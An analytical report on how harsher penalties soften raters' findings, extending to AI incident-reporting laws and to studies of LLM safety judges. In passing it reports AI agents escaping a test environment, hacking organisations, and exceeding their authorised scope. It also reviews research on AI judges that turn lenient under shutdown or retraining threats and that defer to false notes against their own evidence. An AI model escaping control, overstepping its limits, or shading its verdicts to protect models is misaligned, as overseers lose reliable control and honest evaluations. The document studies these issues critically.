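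The correction is more useful when a company wants to reuse one reference sample for later months or other departments. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate when the true breach rate differs between the reference sample and the new cases, but several rival methods do not. In the earlier example, real breaches fell from 200 to 100 per 1,000, and raters who kept their cut-off recorded 103. The formula converts that count into the true rate of 10%.

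But raters who adjusted to the rarer breaches recorded only 62, which the formula turns into 3%. The company would think it had nearly eliminated the breaches when it had only halved them.

### Corrected rates below zero

The error rates also change when the penalty does. Suppose the company estimated them while falsification led only to a warning, and then introduced dismissal. Recorded breaches fall to 42 per 1,000, and the old error rates give

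(0.042 + 0.955 − 1) / 0.575 = −0.005.

A breach rate of −0.5% is impossible. The formula gives this result because the old raters would have recorded more than 42 breaches by mistake alone.

In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, so the correction could not recover any of them. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue were negative because specificity was estimated from only three labels. Analysts commonly replace a negative estimate with zero. A company that did this after raising a penalty would report that nobody breaks the rule, when the negative estimate was a sign that it should collect new reference judgements.

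### Correcting the training

A developer who has corrected the breach rate knows how many labels are wrong but not which ones. To train a model on softened labels, the developer can build the error rates into the *loss*, the number that training is designed to minimize. A common loss is −ln of the probability that the model assigned to the recorded label.

Suppose a model is 90% sure that a log is false, but the inspector recorded no breach. The ordinary loss is −ln(0.10), or 2.3, which strongly pushes the model towards agreeing with the inspector. The corrected version first asks how likely the inspector was to *record* a breach, given what the model believes:

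0.20 × 0.90 + 0.0025 × 0.10 = 0.18.

The probability of a "no breach" label is then 0.82, and the loss is −ln(0.82), or about 0.2. Training on this label changes the model's prediction little, because these inspectors would probably report no breach even if the log were false.

Reweighting is an alternative. The developer first trains a model to predict how often inspectors record a breach in logs of a given kind. If the model predicts 15% for one kind, then by the formula for the true rate, about 75% of those logs are false. Among those that inspectors marked "no breach", the false share is 0.80 × 0.75 / 0.85, or about 70%. The developer then enters each log marked "no breach" in the training data twice, as a breach with a weight of 0.7 and as a non-breach with a weight of 0.3. For logs in which inspectors record a breach 1% of the time, the weight for a breach is 0.03.

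Both methods assume that inspectors overlook strong and weak cases equally often. That may be roughly true if inspectors excuse people out of pity, but it is false if they have raised their threshold, because they then miss the doubtful breaches and catch the obvious ones. Correcting the loss makes sense if the reference sample shows that inspectors overlook clear falsifications as often as doubtful ones.

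If the missing breaches are mostly doubtful ones, it is better to keep the model's scores and lower the cut-off for flagging a case, from 2.84 back to 1.69 in the running example. This works only if the model ranks the cases below the old cut-off in roughly the right order. It may rank them poorly, because its training labels were the same for a log that just missed the threshold and one that was plainly honest.

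### When softening depends on who is judged

Average error rates can make matters worse if raters soften their findings for some people more than for others. Miami's principals seemed to do this for new teachers, and Old Bailey juries for women. Suppose the company has 500 logs from trainees and 500 from experienced staff, and 20% of the logs in each group are false. Inspectors pity the trainees, so they judge them with the cost ratio of 10 and everyone else with the ratio of 1. Across both groups, the sensitivity is 0.41 and the specificity is 0.976. The corrected rates are:

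| | True rate | Recorded rate | Corrected with average error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Experienced staff | 20% | 16% | 35% |
| Everyone | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The correction gets the total exactly right, but it makes experienced staff appear about seven times as likely as trainees to falsify a log, compared with four times in the uncorrected findings. Checking only the total would miss this error. A loss corrected with the same averages would teach a model the same false difference. Leaving job titles out of the data may not prevent this, because shift patterns or the type of work can often indicate who is a trainee.

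The remedy is to estimate the error rates separately for each group, which requires a large enough reference sample from each. The company must also know which groups the inspectors favour. It can test for obvious ones such as age, sex and length of service, but it may not think to test whether inspectors spare people who apologise.

The reference judgements can be soft too. Suppose the specialists who supply them also know about dismissal and use the cost ratio of 3, so they find 91 breaches in 1,000 cases instead of 200. Measured against their judgements, the inspectors catch 42 of 91 breaches and make no false accusations, so the corrected rate is 0.042 / 0.46, or about 9%. That rate still misses more than half of the real breaches, and nothing in the calculation shows this.

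## What softened findings do to oversight records

Managers and regulators reuse old findings, just as model developers do. They work from an *oversight record*, the file of findings, incidents and severity grades that later supervision relies on. It usually shows totals and categories but not how sure raters had to be before recording a finding, so readers can easily mistake a higher threshold for better conduct.

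### Counts and grades

In the worked example, raising the cost ratio from 1 to 10 cut recorded breaches from 160 to 42 in 1,000 cases, although there were 200 real breaches both times. Suppose conduct then worsens and real breaches rise to 300. Raters who keep the stricter cut-off record about 62. Recorded breaches are then 61% lower than before the penalty, even though real breaches have risen by half. About 800 of the 1,000 cases would have to be real breaches before the recorded count returned to 160.

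A regulator who sends inspectors where the most violations are recorded would therefore tend to neglect the rules with the harshest penalties, which usually cover the most dangerous conduct.

Severity grades can mislead even when the total is right. Suppose inspectors handle 50 grave incidents. Twenty are critical, of which 15 cost €60,000 each and five cost €100,000 each. The other 30 are serious and cost €30,000 each. Because a critical grade leads to dismissal, the inspectors downgrade the 15 cheaper critical incidents to serious.

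| Grade | Accurate grades | After downgrading |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 20 incidents, average €70,000 | 5 incidents, average €100,000 |
| Serious | 30 incidents, average €30,000 | 45 incidents, average €40,000 |

The average cost has risen in both grades, although the incidents are the same. Medical statisticians call this illusion stage migration. An analyst could conclude that both kinds of incident are getting worse. A board that reviews every critical incident would now see five of the 20.

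Comparisons between years become unreliable when the penalty changes. After American officials toughened the sanctions for harming nursing home residents, recorded harm fell, but the grades alone cannot show how much of the fall came from better care rather than more lenient grading. Lowering a penalty causes the opposite mistake, so someone who read the Old Bailey's full convictions without knowing about the reforms would have thought that theft was increasing. Correcting the rates for raters' errors helps only if the overseer has reference judgements from before and after the change.

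### Rules for repeat offenders

Many schemes reserve their heaviest sanction for people who break the rules repeatedly. Suppose a contractor commits five breaches and loses its licence after three findings. If raters record each breach with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least three findings is

10s³(1 − s)² + 5s⁴(1 − s) + s⁵.

The terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five findings. At s = 0.62, the share of real breaches caught by the milder standard in the worked example, they add up to 0.344 + 0.281 + 0.092, or about 72%. At s = 0.20, the share caught at the higher threshold, the total is about 6%. Raters using the higher threshold record about a third as many breaches, but the contractor is only a twelfth as likely to lose its licence.

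The loss grows with the number of findings the rule requires:

| Findings needed, after five breaches | Chance at s = 0.62 | Chance at s = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 67% |
| 2 | 93% | 26% |
| 3 | 72% | 6% |

If each breach had a 0.20 chance of leading to a finding, the contractor could commit about 18 breaches before its risk of a third finding matched the risk from five breaches at 0.62.

Findings about the same party are seldom independent. Suppose raters record none of the breaches by half of the contractors and 40% of the breaches by the rest. They still record 20% on average, but no contractor in the first group loses its licence, while 32% of the second group lose theirs after five breaches. The rule then penalises the contractors whom raters did not want to protect, who may not be the worst offenders.

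Raters may also soften only the finding that would trigger the sanction. If they record breaches with probability 0.62 until a contractor has two findings, and with probability 0.20 after that, the chance of a third finding is 33% instead of 72%. About 60% of such contractors would finish with exactly two findings, compared with 21% if raters treated every breach alike. It is therefore worth checking any scheme with this kind of rule for a cluster of contractors one finding short of the sanction.

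New York and Illinois both set higher maximum fines for repeat violations of their laws on frontier AI, the models that take the most computing power to train. In New York, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same figures for Illinois. Five violations could therefore cost a developer up to $13 million if the state established them all. If the state had a 0.62 probability of establishing each one, the expected maximum fine would be about $7.3 million. At a probability of 0.20, it would be about $1.7 million.

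### Who decides that an AI incident happened

Laws that require AI developers to report incidents are new. By July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) details the reporting rules for companies that sign it. A separate duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. The heaviest obligations for those systems start only in December 2027 or August 2028,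 according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

The text of SB 53, from the California Legislature, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three states shorten this to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The rules differ in how sure the developer must be before the clock starts:

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
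|---|---|---|---|
| EU (general-purpose models) | Learning of the model's involvement, or reasonably suspecting that it caused the harm | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of yearly sales |
| California | Discovering the incident | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
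| Illinois | Learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

"Reasonable belief" is a fairly low threshold, expressed in words, since a developer can reasonably believe something without being sure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the same wording in the Illinois law. The law's duties begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

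In all four systems, the developer makes the finding about its own model. It usually holds the best evidence, such as logs and monitoring data, and it bears most of the consequences of a report. Unlike a juror who pities a thief, a company that classifies an event mildly may be protecting itself, although its employees may also want to spare their colleagues.

The state laws punish a developer for failing to report, so higher fines should encourage reporting. But reporting has informal costs, including legal fees, bad publicity, more questions from officials and perhaps an investigation. If a developer expects these to total $5 million, California's maximum fine of $1 million would not make reporting worthwhile on its own, even if the state were certain to discover the incident. Being caught hiding an incident would also damage the developer's reputation.

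The Commission has tried to make reporting less threatening. According to Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has given an assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

### What counts as an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. This event is hard to classify under California's law, which counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could decide in good faith that a break-in fell outside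 both categories.

Deception by a model requires even more interpretation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York counts a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Two careful employees could read the same logs and disagree about whether the increase was material, and such ambiguous evidence leaves the most room for softening a finding.

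A company that leaves out an event because it thinks the law does not apply may be wrong, but it has not softened a finding. Some lawyers argue, for example, that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the Act does apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also consider that incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

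It is also unclear how to count incidents. The EU code lets a company add similar incidents to its report on the first one if they happen close together. This saves paperwork, but a count of reports could then show five break-ins as one. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems for assuming that one system causes one failure. A regulator could count the attack on Hugging Face, which involved more than 700 AI agents, as one incident or as hundreds.

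### What companies reported in 2026

There is good evidence that developers report embarrassing incidents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three organisations during tests. According to The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a European Commission official said that Anthropic and OpenAI had told the Commission about their incidents "before they become public".

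*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August. In November, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists that companies had filed reports but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

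If so, some incidents are missing because nobody at the company noticed them, which is poor detection rather than softening. Others may have fallen outside the definition, or companies may have known about them and classified them mildly. Virkkunen's account does not show which of these explanations apply. On the Friday before she spoke, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe. It also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

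Most recently, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly as late as January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Because proceedings could lead to fines, other developers might conclude that reporting incidents is dangerous. But they might also notice that journalists find out about incidents anyway, and that hiding one would probably look worse.

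### Developers' findings about their own models

Developers also decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Their safety frameworks, which the state laws require large developers to publish, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold can delay its release or restrict who may use it.

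Companies that sign the EU code must define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error, and may proceed only if it is. Otherwise they must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, improve its safeguards and assess it again. The code's example structure makes executives such as the head of research or product responsible for managing these risks, and the same executives would have to explain a delayed launch. An officer who does not run those parts of the business supports and monitors these executives.

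The evidence comes from the developer's own tests and, in many cases, from outside evaluators. The developer must send the AI Office its results, its reasons for going ahead and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples show what a test looks like but are too few to check its conclusion. If a model behaved dangerously in 20% of its answers, five random samples would include no dangerous answer about a third of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and the code lists blinding human annotators as one way to avoid biased labels. Still, Uuk describes an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties rest on companies' declarations about themselves.

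Test results rarely settle the matter without human judgement. In its June 2026 system card, the safety report published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless judged that its models had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both can be true because a model can help experts a great deal without enabling them to create something new. But Anthropic's own employees judge where one ends and the other begins, and Anthropic would face the consequences if a model crossed the threshold.

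The prospect of harm to a company's business does not always prevent a finding, as two decisions that clearly hurt OpenAI's business show. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the level above "High" in its framework for cybersecurity risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then named GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level. In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

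A developer that treats a model as dangerous unless it can rule this out is using a low threshold, which makes it less likely to soften its findings. If it acts at a probability of 10%, the threshold rule implies that it considers a missed danger nine times as bad as an unnecessary safeguard. But the finding about GPT-6 Astra had milder consequences than a ban would have, because OpenAI began releasing the model two days later with its most powerful cyber abilities restricted. People may find it easier to record a danger when they can still release a limited version. Outsiders also seldom hear about dangers that a company's staff discussed and dismissed.

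In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new policy that dropped a commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change does not alter what a model can do or what the tests show, but if fear of a pause had been softening findings, Anthropic's staff should now be more willing to say that a model has crossed a threshold. More such findings after February could mean that models are more dangerous, that staff are more candid, or both.

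Under state law, a large developer in California or New York can also be fined for breaking its own framework. Once it records that a model has crossed a threshold, it must apply the safeguards it promised or risk a fine. If it records that the model fell just short, it avoids both the safeguards and the fine unless someone can show that the finding was false. California also exempts reasonable, good-faith statements about catastrophic risk. This protects honest mistakes, but it may also protect a developer that sees the evidence as weaker than it is because it worries about the consequences.

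Illinois will require a yearly independent audit of compliance, but the developer hires the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

### What data would show softening

None of this evidence measures how much penalties soften findings. It includes no case in which the penalty changed while the facts being judged stayed the same, and few reference judgements that outsiders could compare with a developer's own.

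The most useful missing record is a list of events that developers considered reporting but decided not to. Developers use California's form to explain why an incident qualifies as critical, but they fill it in only for incidents that do. The EU code is more promising because it requires companies to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and to keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. If companies also kept records of borderline cases, people who did not know the consequences of reporting could judge a mixture of reported and unreported events, and an overseer could compare their judgments with the companies'.

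The public summaries will be much less informative. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Both states exempt the underlying reports from public disclosure. This protects trade secrets and may encourage candour, but outsiders will not be able to regrade individual incidents using only the totals.

Dates in incident reports could give an early sign of reluctance. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), a draft form for high-risk systems, has the company state when it detected an incident and when it realised that it had to report it. If the gap between those dates grew after the Commission started to impose fines, companies might be hesitating longer over their findings, or they might be facing harder cases. Someone would have to read the files to find out which.

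New York's penalties take effect in January 2027 while California's stay the same, but comparing the two states will probably make a poor natural experiment. The same few developers report to both, and a company that adopts one reporting policy for the whole country will show no difference between them even if the new fines affect it. There may also be too few incidents, because a test like the one for the safety logs needs hundreds of judgements under each penalty, and no state is likely to receive that many reports in a year.

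A developer could get a clearer answer by giving its assessors the test results of older models. It would tell half of them that crossing the threshold delays a release by three months, and the other half that it only requires extra monitoring. The experiment would probably understate how much assessors soften findings about a model awaiting release, because they would know that the older models were already in use.

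## Whether AI models used as raters soften too

A company that thinks its raters are too lenient may consider replacing them with a language model, which has no clients to lose or paperwork to avoid. AI developers already use *AI judges*, models that read another model's work and record whether it is safe or correct. A judge trained on labels from lenient raters will reproduce their leniency whatever its instructions. A judge trained without such labels might still become more lenient if its instructions mention a penalty, because it learned from the writing of people who react that way.

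### One experiment with stated consequences

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested this with 1,520 fixed responses to questions from three benchmarks. HarmBench and WildGuard test how models handle harmful requests, while MT-Bench contains general questions. The responses were split equally among good answers, subtly harmful or flawed answers, refusals, and openly harmful answers.

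Three openly available models from 2024 and early 2025 labelled every response "safe" or "unsafe" under four prompts, making 18,240 judgements in all. One prompt was neutral. Each of the others added that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that such models would be permanently shut down, or that models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

The paper's main example is a small version of DeepSeek-R1 judging the subtly harmful HarmBench answers. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% under the deployment prompt, a fall of 9.8 percentage points and the largest on the two safety benchmarks. At one point the paper attributes this fall to the shutdown prompt, but the fall under that prompt was only 2.3 points. DeepSeek-V3 had a larger fall on the flawed MT-Bench answers, from 73.8% to 61.3%, but that is a difference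 of ten answers out of 80. "Unsafe" is also an odd label for those answers, since they may merely be wrong.

Some of the HarmBench results look like the effect of a higher threshold for labelling an answer unsafe. Under the neutral prompt, the third judge, Qwen2.5, labelled 38.7% of the subtly harmful answers and 10.0% of the good ones unsafe. Under the retraining prompt, it labelled 32.7% and 7.3% unsafe, so it missed more harmful answers but wrongly flagged fewer good ones. If the subtly harmful answers count as breaches and the good ones as innocent, d′, which measures how well the judge separates the two, is 1.0 under both prompts, while the cut-off rises from 1.28 to 1.45.

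### Counting the lenient results

Gupta and colleagues argue that AI judges reliably become lenient when a prompt mentions consequences. They divide the results on the two safety benchmarks into 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, benchmark, type of response and consequence, and report that 58 of them were lenient. That count includes cells in which nothing changed, and their detailed figures give 56, not 58:

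| Consequence in the prompt | Fewer "unsafe" verdicts | No change | More "unsafe" verdicts | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining after low scores | 19 | 3 | 2 | −2.2 |
| Shutdown after low scores | 15 | 3 | 6 | −1.3 |
| Deployment after high scores | 12 | 4 | 8 | −1.2 |

The paper gives larger average shifts of −3.0, −2.6 and −3.0, which it describes as averages over both benchmarks, but for Qwen2.5 they match the HarmBench results alone. This matters because most of the effect is on HarmBench, where "unsafe" verdicts fell in 30 of 36 cells, by 2.7 points on average. On WildGuard they fell in 16 of 36, and the average shift was only −0.5. Under the deployment prompt, DeepSeek-R1 became 9.8 points more lenient on subtly harmful answers in HarmBench but 2.4 points stricter on the same type in WildGuard.

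The cells are not independent, because Gupta and colleagues compared all three consequence prompts with the same neutral run. If they were independent, 46 falls against 16 rises would be very unlikely to happen by chance, even leaving out the unchanged cells. But if the neutral run happened to produce a few extra "unsafe" verdicts, the judge would look lenient under all three prompts. For example, Qwen2.5 labelled 15 of the 150 good HarmBench answers unsafe under the neutral prompt and 11 under each of the others. This counts as three lenient cells, though it could be a single real effect or a chance high count in the neutral run. Repeating the neutral run would have shown how much the verdicts vary when the prompt stays the same.

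The researchers also applied McNemar's paired test to five of the largest shifts, and all were statistically significant. This is better evidence that some prompts changed some verdicts. But the researchers picked those shifts from about a hundred because they were large, so their measured sizes are probably exaggerated.

### Retraining, shutdown and deployment

Permanent shutdown had a larger effect than retraining on the AI judges' verdicts in only six of the 24 comparisons, a smaller effect in 12, and the same effect in six. Gupta and colleagues had predicted that shutdown would have the larger effect, as it should if harsher penalties soften an AI judge's verdicts.

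The two prompts also differ in more than the penalty. The retraining prompt describes the retraining as a way "to improve their alignment and capabilities", which does not sound much like a punishment. The shutdown prompt calls the evaluation "a critical safety audit", which could make a judge stricter and hide any leniency caused by the penalty. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that severe penalties make AI judges more lenient, but it does not rule it out.

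The deployment result is harder to reconcile with softening. A dangerous model that passes will reach millions of users, which raises C_FN and should lower the threshold for an "unsafe" verdict. Gupta and colleagues therefore expected stricter verdicts, yet the 9.8-point fall occurred under this prompt. The result could still count as softening if a low score penalises the judged model by denying it reward, much as a poor appraisal denies an employee a pay rise. But almost any consequence would then count as a penalty, and a study that finds leniency under all of them provides little evidence about the effect of severity.

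The researchers suggest that training on human preferences has made models avoid conflict when a lot seems to depend on a verdict, but they did not test this. Any extra paragraph headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" may change some verdicts, whatever it says, and they did not try a prompt with an irrelevant paragraph of the same length.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

LLM safety judges can change their verdicts when only the wording of a policy changes. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, first ran identical prompts three times to measure how often each judge's verdicts varied. They then rewrote the safety policy in ways that human annotators certified as equivalent. These rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the ordinary variation between runs. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front caused the most disruption in three of the four main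 judges.

That figure is close to the 9.8-point fall for DeepSeek-R1, but the two are not directly comparable. Weng and colleagues counted changes in both directions, whereas Gupta and colleagues measured the net shift towards "safe". If verdicts were randomly reshuffled, many could change without any net shift.

The judges did follow real changes to the policy. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict version with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe". They also tested a much newer and larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For that model, rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed no more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt. If the leniency in the 2024 and 2025 models came mostly from sensitivity to wording, it might be smaller in a model like this.

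Telling an AI judge how strictly to mark can have a much larger effect. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), a study of university exam marking, found that a short "strict grader" introduction made 14 of 17 open models too inaccurate to use. The study traced the loss of accuracy to two sentences about withholding credit rather than to the stern tone. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that a "lenient" instruction led one small model to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, while a "strict" one led another to reject correct solutions. The best judges in that study barely changed.

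Instructions such as "give partial credit" differ from a stated penalty because they ask the judge to apply a different standard. A judge that scores more leniently after such an instruction is doing what the user asked, though it may overdo it. A judge told only that low scores lead to shutdown hasn't been asked to change its standard. If a prompt combines an instruction with a penalty, as in "be careful, because people lose their jobs over this", researchers can't tell which part affected the scores.

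### A false note from an expert

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied AI judges that can run code and query databases to check whether another AI system completed a task. Before the judge began, they gave it a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and found that it failed, or that it succeeded. They ran each case three times with the note and three times without, and compared the majority verdicts, a control that the stakes experiment lacks. Depending on the judge and the tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it.

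In a related test, a note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of equal length. A note claiming that the work contained a particular kind of error had a much larger effect, so extra text alone could not explain the result. Comparing a shutdown threat with irrelevant text of equal length would similarly show whether judges respond to the threat or just to a longer prompt.

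On four of the five sets of tasks, notes claiming failure also led the judges to reject good work more often than notes claiming success led them to approve bad work. This counts against the idea that AI judges become lenient whenever a prompt gives them a reason to think the verdict matters. However, the notes stated what the verdict should be, which a penalty does not.

### What the written reasoning can reveal

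DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so Gupta and colleagues searched that text for words about retraining, shutdown and other consequences. They report no match in 4,560 judgements and conclude that reading the reasoning does not reveal the bias.

An exact zero is suspicious, because the search list included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", and thousands of passages about weapons, drugs and dangerous chemicals should contain at least a few of them by chance. The software may not have captured any of the reasoning. The detailed results also cover only 3,460 of the 4,560 judgements, and for MT-Bench they include nine to 13 of the 80 responses in each cell.

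Even if the model's reasoning really never mentioned the consequence, that would not show that the model was hiding anything. The wording of a prompt may shift a verdict slightly without the consequence coming up at any step in the reasoning. The paper calls its result "evaluation faking", which implies an intention that the paper has no evidence for.

In other cases, a judge's written reasoning can be informative. Brown and colleagues used another model to compare each judge's work with and without the expert's note. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful verdict changes, the judge checked the evidence, wrote down the right conclusion, and then gave the opposite verdict in deference to the expert. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly and failed the work anyway. This resembles downgrading in that the record contradicts evidence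 the judge had accepted, which someone reading the file would notice. Smaller judges' errors more often came from inventing evidence or stopping the investigation too early.

### Lenient without any penalty

Many AI judges are lenient when nobody mentions a consequence. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,019 recordings of AI agents using computers. Three people labelled each recording, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones, especially when the agent had said it was finished. On a harder subset, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time, and the average was 52%.

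Under the strict human standard, an answer counted as a failure if the agent had not obtained or checked it through the computer, even if it was correct. The judges had the same rule in their prompt, so its strictness does not excuse their errors. The study attached no penalty to any verdict, so it shows general leniency rather than softening in response to penalties.

General leniency also depends on which model judges and how much guidance it gets. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models mark 600 answers to very difficult questions, with the correct answers supplied. They measured leniency as the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer. Detailed prompts lowered that share by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1, while accuracy stayed close to its average of 96.5%.

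These shifts involve few answers. A judge that is 96.5% accurate makes about 21 mistakes in 600 answers, so a shift of 28.9 points is about six answers. But the study cannot detect leniency that nearly all the judges share. For 553 of the 600 answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the verdict shared by at least 90% of the judge set-ups as the ground truth, so an answer that nearly all of them wrongly accepted counted as correct.

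Changing the judge model can therefore hide or mimic the effect of a new penalty, just as changing reviewers can. An AI judge that ignores penalties can also catch fewer breaches than a lenient human if it is worse at telling breaches from acceptable conduct. In the running example, a human rater with d′ = 2 who weighs a false accusation ten times as heavily as a missed breach catches 40 of 200 breaches and makes 2 false accusations. An AI judge that weighs both errors equally but has d′ = 1, about what Qwen2.5 achieved on the subtly harmful HarmBench answers, catches 38 and makes 24 false accusations.

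### The missing comparison with people

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the stakes experiment on current models, or a study that gives people and AI judges the same cases with the same stated penalty. The closest comparison with humans is *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), in which language models play jurors in controversial criminal cases. Their verdicts are consistent with some findings about real jurors, such as that first impressions persist and political views influence decisions. The study examines defendants' statements and jurors' backgrounds, so it does not show whether simulated jurors would hesitate to convict if the sentence were long.

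In the stakes experiment, the penalty also falls on another AI model, whereas an inspector's finding can cost a person their job. An AI judge that becomes more lenient when a model could be shut down might soften more, or not at all, when an employee could be dismissed. The humans in such a comparison may not soften either, since most mock jurors in the experiments with prison terms did not.

The company with the falsified safety logs could run the missing test itself by adding an AI judge to its comparison of a warning, dismissal and an irrelevant statement. The AI judge would be easier to test than the inspectors because it can judge every log under all three versions with no memory of its earlier answers. The company can also repeat each version to measure how much the AI's judgments vary when the wording stays the same.

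The company would still need many logs to detect an effect as small as those in the stakes experiment. If dismissal made 6% of verdicts milder and 4% harsher, a net shift of 2 points, the company would need about 2,000 logs judged under both penalties for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. It would also need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, because a result for one model doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

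## How to set up labelling and auditing so that findings hold

The penalty and the form that inspectors fill in can each encourage mild findings, and both stay the same when an AI judge replaces the inspectors. The people who run a scheme can change them, and the size of the penalty is the natural place to start.

### The size of the penalty

In *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, Andreoni (1991) concluded that fines should rise with the seriousness of the offence. He argued that courts which convict only beyond reasonable doubt will convict less often as the fine rises, so maximum fines for everything might encourage crime. Earlier economic models had treated the size of a fine and the chance of paying it as separate choices, which suggested that an authority could inspect rarely and impose the largest possible fine for every breach.

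Suppose the fine for a breach is 10 units and raters record 62% of breaches, as they did under the milder standard in the worked example. The expected fine for a breach is then 0.62 × 10 = 6.2 units. If the company triples the fine to 30 and raters then record only 20% of breaches, the expected fine is 0.20 × 30 = 6.0 units. Tripling the fine therefore adds no deterrence, and the company records about two-thirds fewer breaches.

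Innocent people are sometimes penalised too, so deterrence depends on how much higher the expected penalty is for someone who breaks the rule than for someone who obeys it. In the worked example, raters wrongly record 4.5% of innocent cases under the milder standard and 0.25% under the stricter one. The difference in expected penalties therefore still barely changes, from 5.75 units before the increase to 5.92 after it.

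A higher fine lowers the expected penalty only if the chance of a finding falls by a larger factor than the fine rises. This happens only if raters react strongly to the fine. If tripling the fine raised their cost ratio from 1 to only 3, instead of to 10, they would still record about 40% of breaches, and the expected penalty would nearly double to about 12 units.

Abolishing the death penalty raised convictions by Old Bailey juries for violent and sexual offences by 37%, so hanging would have deterred less than transportation only if defendants thought it less than 1.37 times as bad, and few can have thought that. The calculation leaves out victims who never prosecuted, but it suggests that Andreoni's warning that harsher penalties can encourage crime applies only in extreme cases. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a harsher penalty deters less than its size suggests, and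 that the company loses part of its record by imposing it.

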